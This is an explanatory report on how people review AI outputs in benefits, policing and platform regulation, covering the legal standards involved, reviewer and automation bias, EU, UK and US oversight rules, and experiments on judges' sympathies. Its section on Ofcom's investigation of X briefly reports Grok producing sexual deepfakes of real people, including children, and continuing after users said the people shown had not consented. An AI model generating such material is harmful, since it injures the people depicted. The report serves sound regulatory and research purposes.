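# Human review of AI outputs in regulation and enforcement: legal standards and reviewer bias

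## What is a reviewer of AI output asked to decide?

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system has produced before a public authority acts on it, or judges whether the output itself breaks the law. Authorities use AI systems to select benefit claims for checking, estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date, match faces and draft decisions. An AI output here is any score, flag, match, recommendation or text from such a system that a person, the reviewer, must accept, change or reject.

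Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, a study of the EU's AI Act, find three hopes for human review in the literature on AI regulation: that the reviewer will catch the machine's errors and biases, that somebody will be answerable for the result, and that the decision will take account of the individual's circumstances. All three assume that reviewers apply the legal test, meaning the conditions that must hold before an authority may find a breach or take a measure. But a reviewer can also decide out of dislike or pity for the person in the file, or out of faith in the machine, and the decision may look the same from outside.

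### Two review tasks

The term "review" covers two quite different jobs. In one, the AI output is evidence about a person, and the reviewer checks it before the authority acts. Corrêa and colleagues mention border police, who receive AI analyses of airline passenger records. These analyses give only a probability, and the police decide whether to investigate a traveller further.

Britain's benefits ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), offers a current example. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance payment, and a machine-learning model flags requests with a high risk of fraud. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the ministry's top official to Parliament, reports that staff reviewed and rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests that the model had identified over three years. In November 2026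 the ministry was also testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for a "Targeted Case Review", which checks whether payments are correct. Staff make every decision on these claims, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records a minister's answer of 22 October 2026 that the DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the trial, since a case review is a check for accuracy and need not lead to a fraud investigation. But it would be wrong to describe the DWP's models as accusing claimants of fraud.

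In the other job, the AI output is itself the suspected breach. Ofcom, the British media regulator, began investigating the social network X in January 2026 after reports that people were using the account of X's Grok chatbot to make and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Ofcom was still deciding in mid-October whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act. A chatbot that advised a landlord to turn away tenants of a certain nationality would raise a similar question under discrimination law.

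This second kind of work will increase. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the most heavily regulated class of services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The resulting duties include removing illegal content, according to the Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

This difference affects how reviewers can go wrong. A benefits officer who opens a file that a machine has already flagged as suspicious can defer to the machine. Someone judging a Grok image has no such flag to defer to, unless a second AI system has sorted the images beforehand. That reviewer is more likely to be swayed by their own reaction to the picture, or by their opinion of the company and its owner.

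### How a legal test works

Applying a legal test takes four steps, and their order matters. The reviewer first splits the test into its conditions, then finds the facts for each condition, and then decides whether the evidence meets the standard of proof, which is the degree of certainty the law requires. Finally, the reviewer makes any choice the law leaves open, but only if every condition is met.

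The Grok case shows how much depends on the first step. Ofcom has to establish more than that vile images exist. Its question is whether X complied with particular duties, and it has examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X's moderators handled the reports. The law must also cover the service in the first place. When it opened the case, Ofcom made clear that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images inside the standalone Grok service, because the Act has gaps in its coverage of chatbots. Two identical pictures could thus fall on different sides of the line according to where somebody made them. A reviewer who went by revulsion would treat them alike, and would be wrong in law. (Ofcom did obtain restrictions on standalone Grok, but by talking to the company.)

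The facts a reviewer needs are often not in the AI output. CNA cites a Reuters finding that Grok kept producing sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented. If an offence depends on consent, the reviewer cannot decide from the image alone and needs to see the prompt or ask the person depicted.

The standard of proof differs between fields and between stages of one case. Civil and administrative decisions in Britain mostly require that a fact be more likely than not, while a criminal conviction requires much stronger proof. Ofcom needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that X failed in its duties before it may issue a provisional view. X then has the right to reply before Ofcom makes its final decision.

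A risk score alone is not proof of this kind. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, explains that such a tool produces a probability, say 65 per cent, which someone must then turn into a label such as "high risk". The review stresses that choosing the cut-off is a normative decision, not an empirical one. A "high risk" label therefore depends in part on how many false alarms an agency will accept. Even a sound probability of 65 per cent does not by itself meet a "more likely than not" standard, because that standard applies to all the evidence about the person, while the score sums up only the data the tool received.

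A flag, then, is a reason to review a case. In its October 2026 press release, *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, the Department for Work and Pensions describes a scheme in which banks flag accounts that may breach benefit rules, and says a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing". The scheme uses data matching, which the ministry does not describe as AI. IBTimes UK cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, which found that only 21 per cent of Targeted Case Reviews identify a payment error. A reviewer who presumed an error in every selected claim would be wrong about most of them.

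### Rules, standards and discretion

A precise legal rule leaves the reviewer little to decide. If the rule prohibits "driving at over 50 km/h", the legislature has already set the limit, and any remaining dispute is about facts, such as whether the speed camera worked. An open standard, such as "driving at an unreasonable speed", requires the reviewer to first decide what speed was reasonable given the road, the weather and the people nearby, and then compare the driver's speed with it.

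Both forms have drawbacks. The rule catches a driver doing 53 on an empty road at dawn but allows one doing 45 in fog beside a school. The standard allows sensible decisions about both drivers, but two conscientious reviewers may disagree about either one. It also makes bias easier to hide, because a reviewer who dislikes young men in loud cars can act on that dislike without having to misread the speed, as the rule would require.

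X's dealings with Ofcom include both forms, though as promises and concerns rather than statutory tests. X undertook to review reported terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 per cent of it within 48 hours. Its first quarterly figures met those targets, but Ofcom still has "ongoing concerns" about whether X is effective at taking illegal material down, which review times cannot show. Some content is clearly illegal, while other cases are disputed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images generated with Grok and spread on X at 23,000 or more, and contrasts such material with more contested forms of harmful content. Reviewer bias has more opportunity to affect decisions in the contested cases.

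Discretion is a choice that the law deliberately leaves to the decision-maker, usually after the legal conditions are met. For example, the Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's global revenue, and the Commission must choose the amount within that limit. An open standard gives no such freedom. A reviewer who applies "unreasonable speed" has to judge whether the speed was unreasonable and cannot let a driver off out of sympathy, though a reviewer with discretion over the penalty may be free to consider the driver's hardship.

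### Bias, noise and trust in the machine

Reviewer bias occurs when a reviewer's own prejudices, sympathies or beliefs systematically influence their decisions. The reviewer responds to legally irrelevant factors, which are features of the case that the law does not allow to affect the decision, such as a claimant's ethnicity or likeability. This bias can help or harm the person concerned.

Noise is variation in decisions that follows no pattern, between reviewers or within the same reviewer, on files that the law treats alike. If twenty officers receive copies of one file and five find a breach, their disagreement is noise. If the agency then changes only the claimant's surname and eleven find a breach, and the gap persists over many such files, the surname is biasing their decisions.

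Researchers do not all use "bias" and "noise" this way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the machine's prediction as Ŷ_M = f(X), where X stands for recorded characteristics such as age, charges and criminal history. They write the judge's prediction as Ŷ_H = g(X, U, ε), where U covers facts about the case that are missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε covers striking but uninformative cues, such as demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. They call all of ε "noise". Under the definitions used here, a judge who regularly rates nervous defendants less favourably is biased, and only the erratic part of ε is noise.

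More fundamentally, the scheme sorts cues by whether they help predict an outcome, whereas the law sorts them by whether the decision-maker may use them. Ethnicity may correlate with an outcome in the data even though the decision-maker is forbidden to use it. A letter in the file that proves a date may decide the case even if it doesn't help predict fraud in general.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) separates two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, for example when an officer passes over an obviously false claim with a low score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation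 bias with algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to give a machine's advice too little weight.

Selective adherence means that a reviewer follows the machine's output when it matches a prior belief or stereotype and rejects it when it does not. An officer who thinks that foreigners cheat may accept every flag on a foreign claimant and find reasons to reject the same flag on anyone else. The officer's overall acceptance rate can hide this completely. If half the flags concern foreigners, the officer accepts half of all flags and appears neither too trusting of the machine nor too distrustful.

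Lawful discretion is none of these. When the law permits either a warning or a fine on the same facts, two officers who choose differently for permitted reasons have both applied it correctly. Large differences may still breach a duty of equal treatment, and discretion is not always easy to tell from noise. An officer who fines only foreigners is biased, whatever range of penalties the statute allows. Some of the confusion arises because "discretion" has another meaning. When Green warns that "human discretion" lets people inject new inconsistency and bias into decisions, he means their freedom to depart from the algorithm, which exists even where the legal test leaves no choice.

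The proper role of sympathy is harder to decide. Corrêa and colleagues count empathy among the legitimate purposes of human oversight. They describe a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns of a disability or trouble at home, and arranges more time or a different form of assessment. The example is persuasive because the teacher's concern leads to facts that allow a school to adjust its arrangements. Sympathy can likewise prompt a benefits officer to check whether there was a good reason for a late form, where the law recognises one, but it cannot replace that check.

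### One flag, four reviewers

A hypothetical benefit scheme asks claimants to declare earnings within 7 days of payment, but treats a declaration as valid up to day 30. A breach therefore requires that the claimant received earnings and did not declare them by day 30. The scheme leaves no discretion on either of these conditions.

A claimant receives £400 on 3 March. On 15 March, an AI system compares payroll data with the claim, correctly finds that the payment has not been declared, and flags the claim for undeclared income with a score of 91 out of 100. The claimant declares the payment on 24 March, 21 days after receiving it, which is after the ordinary deadline but within the permitted period. When the file reaches a reviewer in April, it contains both the flag and the dated declaration.

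The first reviewer reads the conditions, checks the dates and clears the claimant. The second thinks the claimant seems shifty and confirms the flag. The third sees 91 and also confirms the flag. The fourth notices that the claimant has three children and owes rent, feels sorry for her, and clears her without opening the declaration.

The second and fourth reviewers show reviewer bias, though the fourth's answer happens to be right. The third shows automation bias, specifically an error of commission. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes one explanation for such rubber-stamping, that the person may lack "the time, context or skills" for an adequate decision. It adds that people may follow the computer to limit their own responsibility, so the third reviewer may have followed the score without believing it.

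The agency's log will contain two overrides, that is, decisions to depart from the AI output, and two confirmations. Anyone who took overrides as a sign of careful review would give the first and fourth reviewers equal credit. The reasons come apart only when something in the file changes:

| Reviewer | File as it stands | Declared on day 48 instead | Score of 12 instead of 91 | A different claimant, same dates |
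|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, checks the dates | No breach | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Second, distrusts the claimant | Breach | Breach | Breach | May change |
| Third, follows the score | Breach | Breach | No breach | Breach |
| Fourth, pities the claimant | No breach | No breach | No breach | May change |
| Correct answer | No breach | Breach | No breach | No breach |

If the declaration came on day 48, the second and third reviewers would reach the correct result for the same bad reasons as before, and the fourth would now be wrong. Only the first reviewer's answers follow the dates in every column. We can't tell from one decision whether the second reviewer is showing selective adherence, which would take a series of files to detect.

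Written reasons would not reliably show why a reviewer reached a decision. The second reviewer could write that the claimant "did not declare the income by the due date". This is true of the 7-day deadline and sounds like a legal ground, but it omits the distrust that decided the matter. An agency that wants to know the real grounds needs another method, such as varying test files as in the table.

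Real figures have the same limit. Officers may have checked all 7,000 rejected requests in Schofield's letter carefully and rejected each one correctly, but the count would be the same if some officers had simply followed the model's warning. Schofield also writes that the DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure what share of advance requests is fraudulent, so there is no exact fraud rate to compare the rejections with.

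## What does the law require of the reviewer?

In the example of the late declaration, benefit law already specifies which dates the reviewer must check. Rules on AI add to that law, and nearly all of them concern the reviewer's relation to the AI: who must look at its output, what that person must understand, and whether they must be free to reject it. Of the regimes below, only the EU rules on air passenger data, as the EU's highest court interprets them, require an authority to set criteria for its staff to use when confirming or rejecting a match.

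### The AI Act's duties on providers and deployers

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, such as a benefits agency or police force, which uses it. Their oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I.

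The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to ensure that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. The provider must enable the deployer's staff to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Staff must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. These duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so their extent varies with the system and its risks.

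For the fraud flag in the earlier example, the provider would have to explain that the score of 91 is based on payroll data and ignores any later declaration. The reviewer would also need a working way to reject the flag. Article 14 would not help the reviewer decide whether a declaration on day 21 is in time, which is a question of benefit law.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to someone being detained.

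The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects solely because a system has matched someone's face in recorded footage.

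"Support" could be read to include enough time, but Article 26 sets no minimum time per file or maximum caseload. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Corrêa and colleagues argue that the Act only partly turns the hopes for human review into rules. They note, among other gaps, that it lacks provisions on how organisations arrange oversight and how long it must last.

These duties do not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026 published on EUR-Lex, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms that the wording of the deployer's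 duty to assign competent people did not change.

Older systems have more time to comply. If a public authority starts using a fraud model in November 2027 and nobody significantly changes its design, the authority and the provider have until 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also softened the Act's article on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires deployers to choose competent people for oversight.

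Until the standards are ready, agencies have only provisional advice. The Spanish AI supervisor's guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025) is not legally binding and refers to a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that was still in draft. The guide derives two basic conditions from the article: a human must be present at some point in the process, and people must be able to interpret the system's reasoning and results. An agency could meet both conditions without instructing its reviewers on the legal test.

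### Why the Act names only automation bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act mentions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found very little in the legislative history to explain why. The term was already in the Commission's first draft of April 2021. An opinion of the European Parliament referred to experiments in which AI had gone beyond its supporting role even with a human in the loop, but the final recitals contain no such explanation.

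Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have made this choice because they were more willing to tolerate human error than to let decision-making power shift to machines. On that view, wrongly rejecting a correct flag does less damage than wrongly accepting a false one. This is plausible, but it is a reconstruction, and no legislator is on record as having reasoned this way. The choice may also lead providers to design systems that push reviewers to reject too much, and a wrong rejection can violate someone's rights just as a wrong acceptance can.

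The division of responsibility poorly matches the causes of automation bias. Only the article on providers' duties mentions the bias, and providers control the interface and the instructions. But in the research that Laux and Ruschemeier cite, the causes also include tiredness, heavy workloads, difficult tasks, poor training and a lack of accountability for outcomes, and most of these depend on the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read the provider and deployer articles together. They argue that if deployers must appoint competent and supported people, they must also make those people aware of automation bias, as far as they control its causes. Courts do not have to accept this reading, but rejecting it would leave the duty with the provider, which never meets the reviewer.

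It is also unclear what "aware" requires. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that if a provider simply adds a warning to the manual, somebody has to find out whether it works, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight. Automation bias is hard to prove afterwards, since one wrong decision rarely reveals it. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look at timestamps for signs of inattention.

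They add that proving bias requires a known correct answer, which is often missing in oversight. Suppose a provider of recruitment software promises that the selection rate for women will be at least 80 per cent of the rate for men. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 30 per cent and the men's is 40 per cent, so the ratio is 75 per cent, which misses the provider's target. But the reviewer is not bound by that target and must apply EU non-discrimination law, which relies much more on context and judicial judgement than on fixed ratios. This difficulty is much greater for open standards like this one than for precise rules such as a 30-day limit, where anyone with the file can work out the right answer.

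The Act does not address the reviewer's own prejudice. Corrêa and colleagues argue that human oversight is meant to correct discrimination by the AI system, since its purpose under Article 14 is to reduce risks to fundamental rights. But the only human weakness that Article 14 identifies is too much trust in the output. An officer who accepts flags only on foreigners may still look like a good overseer on paper, because they may know about automation bias, understand the system well and often override it. General non-discrimination law prohibits such conduct, but the oversight rules do not require anyone to look for it.

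Laux and Ruschemeier would widen the focus by adding a clause to the technical standards. The clause would refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, cover all relevant cognitive biases, and bind both providers and deployers. It would therefore include algorithm aversion and confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. But cognitive bias is narrower than reviewer bias as used here. For example, pity for a claimant with three children is not an error in reading a score, and a standard on human-AI interaction could easily omit it.

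Some systems are exempt from the oversight duties. A provider may conclude that a system for one of the listed uses poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier call this a gap in protection, since people can still rely too much on a system that merely "supports" a decision. Under the Omnibus, the provider must still document its assessment and register the system, but with less information than before.

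### When a reviewed decision still counts as automated

An older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, instead restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It exempts decisions that a contract requires, that a law with suitable safeguards authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Police work on criminal offences falls under a separate directive.

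Because of the word "solely", an organisation could try to evade Article 22 by putting a clerk at the end of the process and calling the decision human. EU data protection authorities reject such token involvement in their guidelines on the article. They say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. This report defines meaningful human involvement similarly, but also requires that the reviewer have enough time.

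The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took up the problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that any harm came from the bank's independent decision, but the Court rejected this argument, the National Law Review reports. The Court held that the score itself is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise neither company would have been answerable under Article 22, because the bank could have said its clerk made the decision, and SCHUFA could have said the bank did.

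According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it. It sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

A reviewer's formal power to say no is no longer enough to keep a decision outside Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision may still be automated under that article even when the provider and deployer have met all their AI Act duties and the reviewer knows about automation bias. The judgment concerns credit scores and private contracts, and it leaves open how strongly someone must draw on a score. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that follows nearly every fraud score, but the Court did not decide such a case.

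Article 22 is therefore well suited to the third reviewer in the earlier example, who saw 91 and confirmed the flag. It does little about the second reviewer, who confirmed the flag because the claimant seemed shifty, since a human did make that decision, though badly. Changes to the GDPR proposed alongside the Omnibus were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared.

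### Passenger data and the duty to set review criteria

Border police who receive AI analyses of passenger records work under more specific rules. The EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive of 2016 requires airlines to send booking data to a "passenger information unit" in each member state. The unit automatically compares the data with police databases and with pre-determined criteria meant to indicate terrorism or serious crime. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains that a person must individually review every match.

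Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the system, and in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* reports that the Court recalled the Commission's own finding that five out of six people flagged by the automated check were false matches. In a passage quoted by Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court reasoned that the suitability of the whole system "essentially depends" on the human verification working properly.

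Because so much depended on the reviewers, the Court also required member states to "lay down clear and precise rules" to guide and support them. The passenger information unit must set objective criteria that let its staff check whether, and how far, a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The criteria must also let staff check whether the automated processing, including the databases and indicators it used, was free of discrimination.

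As well as accuracy, the Court wanted a uniform administrative practice that respects non-discrimination, which Verfassungsblog takes to mean consistency across the units of different member states. In this report's terms, the Court was addressing both noise and reviewer bias. Two officers with the same match should ask the same questions, and a passenger's origin should not change the answers. The unit must also document its processing, including the human review, so that others can check whether it was lawful. Police or border authorities must consider the outcome of the human review before taking a measure against someone and, where appropriate, prefer it to the automated result.

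The Court also barred passenger information units from using self-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review, according to IEU Monitoring's summary. The Court reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program produced a match, the individual review risks becoming pointless and the passenger may lose an effective remedy. This is stricter than Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires only that the reviewer can interpret the output with the tools available.

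The judgment leaves the content of the criteria to the member states and their units, and a criterion that looks objective can still be a poor one. "Unusual route for a tourist", for example, would be easy to write down but would leave a prejudiced officer plenty of discretion. The ruling interprets one directive, so it does not necessarily require every tax or benefits agency in the EU to publish review criteria for its flags. A lawyer could argue, however, that other error-prone screening systems need the same safeguard.

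### The United Kingdom

The Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered human checks on face recognition in *Bridges*, decided in August 2020. South Wales Police had scanned crowds with live cameras and compared the faces with watchlists. When the software reported a possible match, an officer compared the images before anyone approached the person. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner whose face the cameras had probably captured, argued that the scheme was unlawful.

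The Court of Appeal agreed with him on several grounds. One concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The police had never tried to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. A lower court had been reassured that an officer checked each match, but the Court of Appeal did not think this "human failsafe" was sufficient. It observed that humans also make mistakes, especially when they identify faces.

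The court also found that the police's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to place on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. *Bridges* therefore requires clearer legal criteria for decisions made before the scan, but it sets no equivalent test for the officer who later has to decide whether two photographs show the same person.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with a definition under which a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (the automated evaluation of personal characteristics). The Act does not specify the knowledge, time or authority a reviewer needs, but ministers may make regulations on which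 cases count as meaningful human involvement.

The same statute makes it easier to justify having no reviewer. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) describes it as a relaxation that permits fully automated decisions in more circumstances, unless they involve special category data, such as data on health or ethnicity. In return, people affected by a significant automated decision must be able to learn about it, comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Human review may therefore happen only after the system has made a decision and someone has complained.

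The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, drafted guidance on these provisions and invited comments until 29 May 2026. Dechert reports that the draft asks businesses to assess the level of human involvement thoroughly and to be cautious about letting a tool make the final decision. In recruitment, the ICO also expects regular tests and monthly reviews for bias. These checks could reveal a prejudiced reviewer through skewed results, but none of these expectations set out how a reviewer should reason about a case.

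Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants broader reform, including an AI bill and a dedicated regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the existing law as "patchy and confused" and lists the limits of human oversight among the problems with current protections. It also objects that powerful AI developers can pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks. The report carries political weight but creates no duties for reviewers.

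The committee thinks British law leaves too much to the users of AI, while Laux and Ruschemeier make nearly the opposite complaint about the AI Act, that the EU has written its awareness duty for developers. Both may be right, since developers know more about how a system fails, but only the agency using it can give its staff more time.

### Federal agencies in the United States

The main American rules are internal instructions to the federal government. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place.

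These safeguards include testing before use, continued monitoring, and training for the people who operate the system and act on its output. Agencies must provide human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable. People harmed by an AI-assisted decision should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer may waive some requirements for a particular use.

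The definition of high-impact AI, like the SCHUFA test, depends on how much weight the output carries, and a system can meet either test even if a human signs the decision. Article 22 prohibits the decision unless an exception applies, whereas the American memorandum allows it with safeguards. The memorandum does not bind courts or state agencies, so it does not cover many of the best-known uses of risk scores, including those in state bail hearings.

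### Presence, influence and legal criteria

"Human oversight" can mean that a person is present and able to intervene, actually influences the result, or decides by criteria fixed beforehand. The table compares the regimes on these points.

| Regime | What it demands of human involvement | Criteria for the review itself |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent people who understand the system and can override it | None |
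| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | A decision that does not draw strongly on the score, unless an exception applies | None |
| Passenger data rules after *Ligue des droits humains* | Individual review of every match | Clear, precise and objective |
| *Bridges* | A human check does not replace tests of the software for bias | None for the match, though required for watchlists and locations |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement, or safeguards if there is none | None |
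| US memorandum M-25-21 | Trained staff and suitable oversight | None |

Even where "None" appears, every regime requires the reviewer to decide by law, because the law that creates the benefit, the offence or the penalty still contains a legal test. British courts can quash an official decision that rests on irrelevant considerations, and American courts can set aside agency action based on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination.

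A court usually examines a decision after the person affected has challenged it, and it relies largely on the written reasons, where the second reviewer's distrust may not show. Under a rule like the one for passenger data, the benefits agency would have to set the reviewer's questions before the file arrived. A form might ask for the date of payment, the date of declaration and the number of days between them. A reviewer who disliked the claimant would then have to enter a false date to confirm the flag, or write down 21 days and find a breach anyway. Either would be much easier to detect.

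These oversight regimes offer little help to reviewers who judge whether the AI output itself breaks the law, since there may be no machine recommendation to resist. These reviewers must rely on the legal test instead. The Omnibus adds a new test. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act will prohibit certain AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A reviewer in such a case will have to decide whether the material is realistic, whether the person is identifiable, what the material shows, and whether the person freely gave specific and informed consent.

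## Can trained lawyers set their feelings aside?

A legal test helps only if the reviewer can apply it without being influenced by anything else. Researchers have studied this ability more closely in judges than in anyone else whose job is to decide by law. One would expect judges to do well, because they have years of legal training, they swear an oath of impartiality, and a higher court can overturn their rulings. Most say they can keep their feelings out of their decisions. Elena Kagan, now a justice of the US Supreme Court, described judging as "law all the way down" at her Senate confirmation hearing in 2010.

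Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, tested that claim on about 1,800 judges in the United States and Canada. The researchers, one of them a federal magistrate judge, spoke at training events for judges between 2008 and 2013. Before explaining their research, they asked the audience to decide a few written cases of about a page each. Each case had at least two versions, which described a different person, motive or crime but were meant to raise the same legal question. The judges answered anonymously, and each read only one randomly assigned version of a case, so if the groups decided differently, the change in the description was the likely reason.

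### Likeable and unlikeable litigants

In one experiment, 508 judges considered the case of a Peruvian man who had bought a fake US entry visa and pasted it into his genuine passport. They had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification document. In one version, the man wanted to earn money in the United States for a liver transplant to save his nine-year-old daughter. In the other, a drug cartel had hired him to find someone who had stolen from it. The man's ultimate purpose is not part of the offence, so the answer should have been the same in both versions. But 44 per cent of the judges who read about the father found that he had committed forgery, compared with 60 per cent of those who read about the man hired by the cartel.

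The federal judges in this group also had to choose a prison sentence, where the law lets them consider motive. They could therefore lawfully act on their sympathy, and they did. Those who found forgery gave the father 5.2 months on average and the cartel's man 7.9. Sympathy also seems to have affected how they read the law, since 49 per cent found forgery in the father's case and 63 per cent in the other. But there were only about 100 federal judges, so this second gap could be due to chance.

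The other five cases used the same design. The table gives the share of judges who ruled for the person described, except in the last row, which gives the median punitive damages judges ordered a polluter to pay.

| Case | Ruling | More sympathetic version | Less sympathetic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake visa | No forgery | Father of a sick child: 56% | Cartel's man: 40% |
| Medical marijuana | Charge dismissed | Accountant dying of cancer: 84% | Unemployed 19-year-old with mild seizures: 54% |
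| Strip search in jail | Policy unconstitutional | Student protester: 84% | Armed robber: 50% |
| Credit card debt | Debt cancelled | Trip to care for a sick mother: 52% | Spring-break holiday: 32% |
| Drugs in a work locker | Evidence excluded | Marijuana: 56% | Heroin: 45% |
| Chemicals dumped in a lake | Punitive damages | Polluter from the same state: $1 million | Polluter from another state: $1.5 million |

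The gap in the locker case is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, though it becomes significant when the researchers exclude one group of judges who had read a milder version. The other gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

Some groups of judges set their feelings aside better than others. The marijuana case depended on whether a doctor's sworn statement counted if the defendant obtained it only after his arrest. Among judges of New York City's criminal court, 38 per cent dismissed the charge against the teenager and 81 per cent dismissed it against the accountant. Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials treated the two almost alike, at 74 and 76 per cent. Specialisation could explain this, but only 36 of these specialists answered. Bankruptcy judges also specialise, and constantly decide whether to cancel debts, yet the mother's illness still affected their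 decisions.

In the strip-search case, the plaintiff argued that a jail's policy of searching every new arrival was unconstitutional in all circumstances. The judges were in effect deciding for every arrestee, so it should not have mattered who sued. When the student sued for herself, 84 per cent of the judges ruled for her, compared with 65 per cent when she sued on behalf of a class of arrestees. The robber won about half the time either way. Wistrich and colleagues suspect that the class action reminded judges of all the people who were not like the student, but the statistical support for this is weak. In an earlier version with 60 appeal judges from Ohio, a Catholic nun did slightly worse than the robber, though the difference could be due to chance.

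These judges still took the law into account. The 16-point gap in the visa case suggests that most of them would have ruled the same way for either man. The researchers had also chosen questions where the law was unclear or the test vague, drawn extreme contrasts between the litigants, and ruled out compromises such as a suspended sentence. They conclude that feelings sway the decision where the law leaves room for doubt, and they expect few judges to defy a clear rule on purpose. They also doubt that the judges knew their feelings were influencing them. A judge who sympathizes with the father probably thinks about the wording of the statute and finds the lenient reading more convincing.

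### Is liking someone an emotion?

Terry Maroney, a law professor who studies judges' emotions, accepts much of this evidence but objects to calling it evidence about emotion. In *Why Choose?* (Maroney, 2015), she argues that the experiments test the "affect heuristic", a mental shortcut in which a quick feeling of liking or disliking replaces the answer to a harder question. An emotion such as anger or compassion usually also contains a judgement that the person can put into words, examine and correct, and it can build up over weeks.

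Her example is a judge who must sentence a drug addict for fraud. The addict wants to recover, and his children will go into foster care if he goes to prison. His victim is an elderly widow who lost her home. A conscientious judge will feel several emotions at once, each for a reason, and must choose a sentence that takes account of them all. A one-page questionnaire about a likeable or unlikeable defendant can't show whether such emotions make decisions better or worse.

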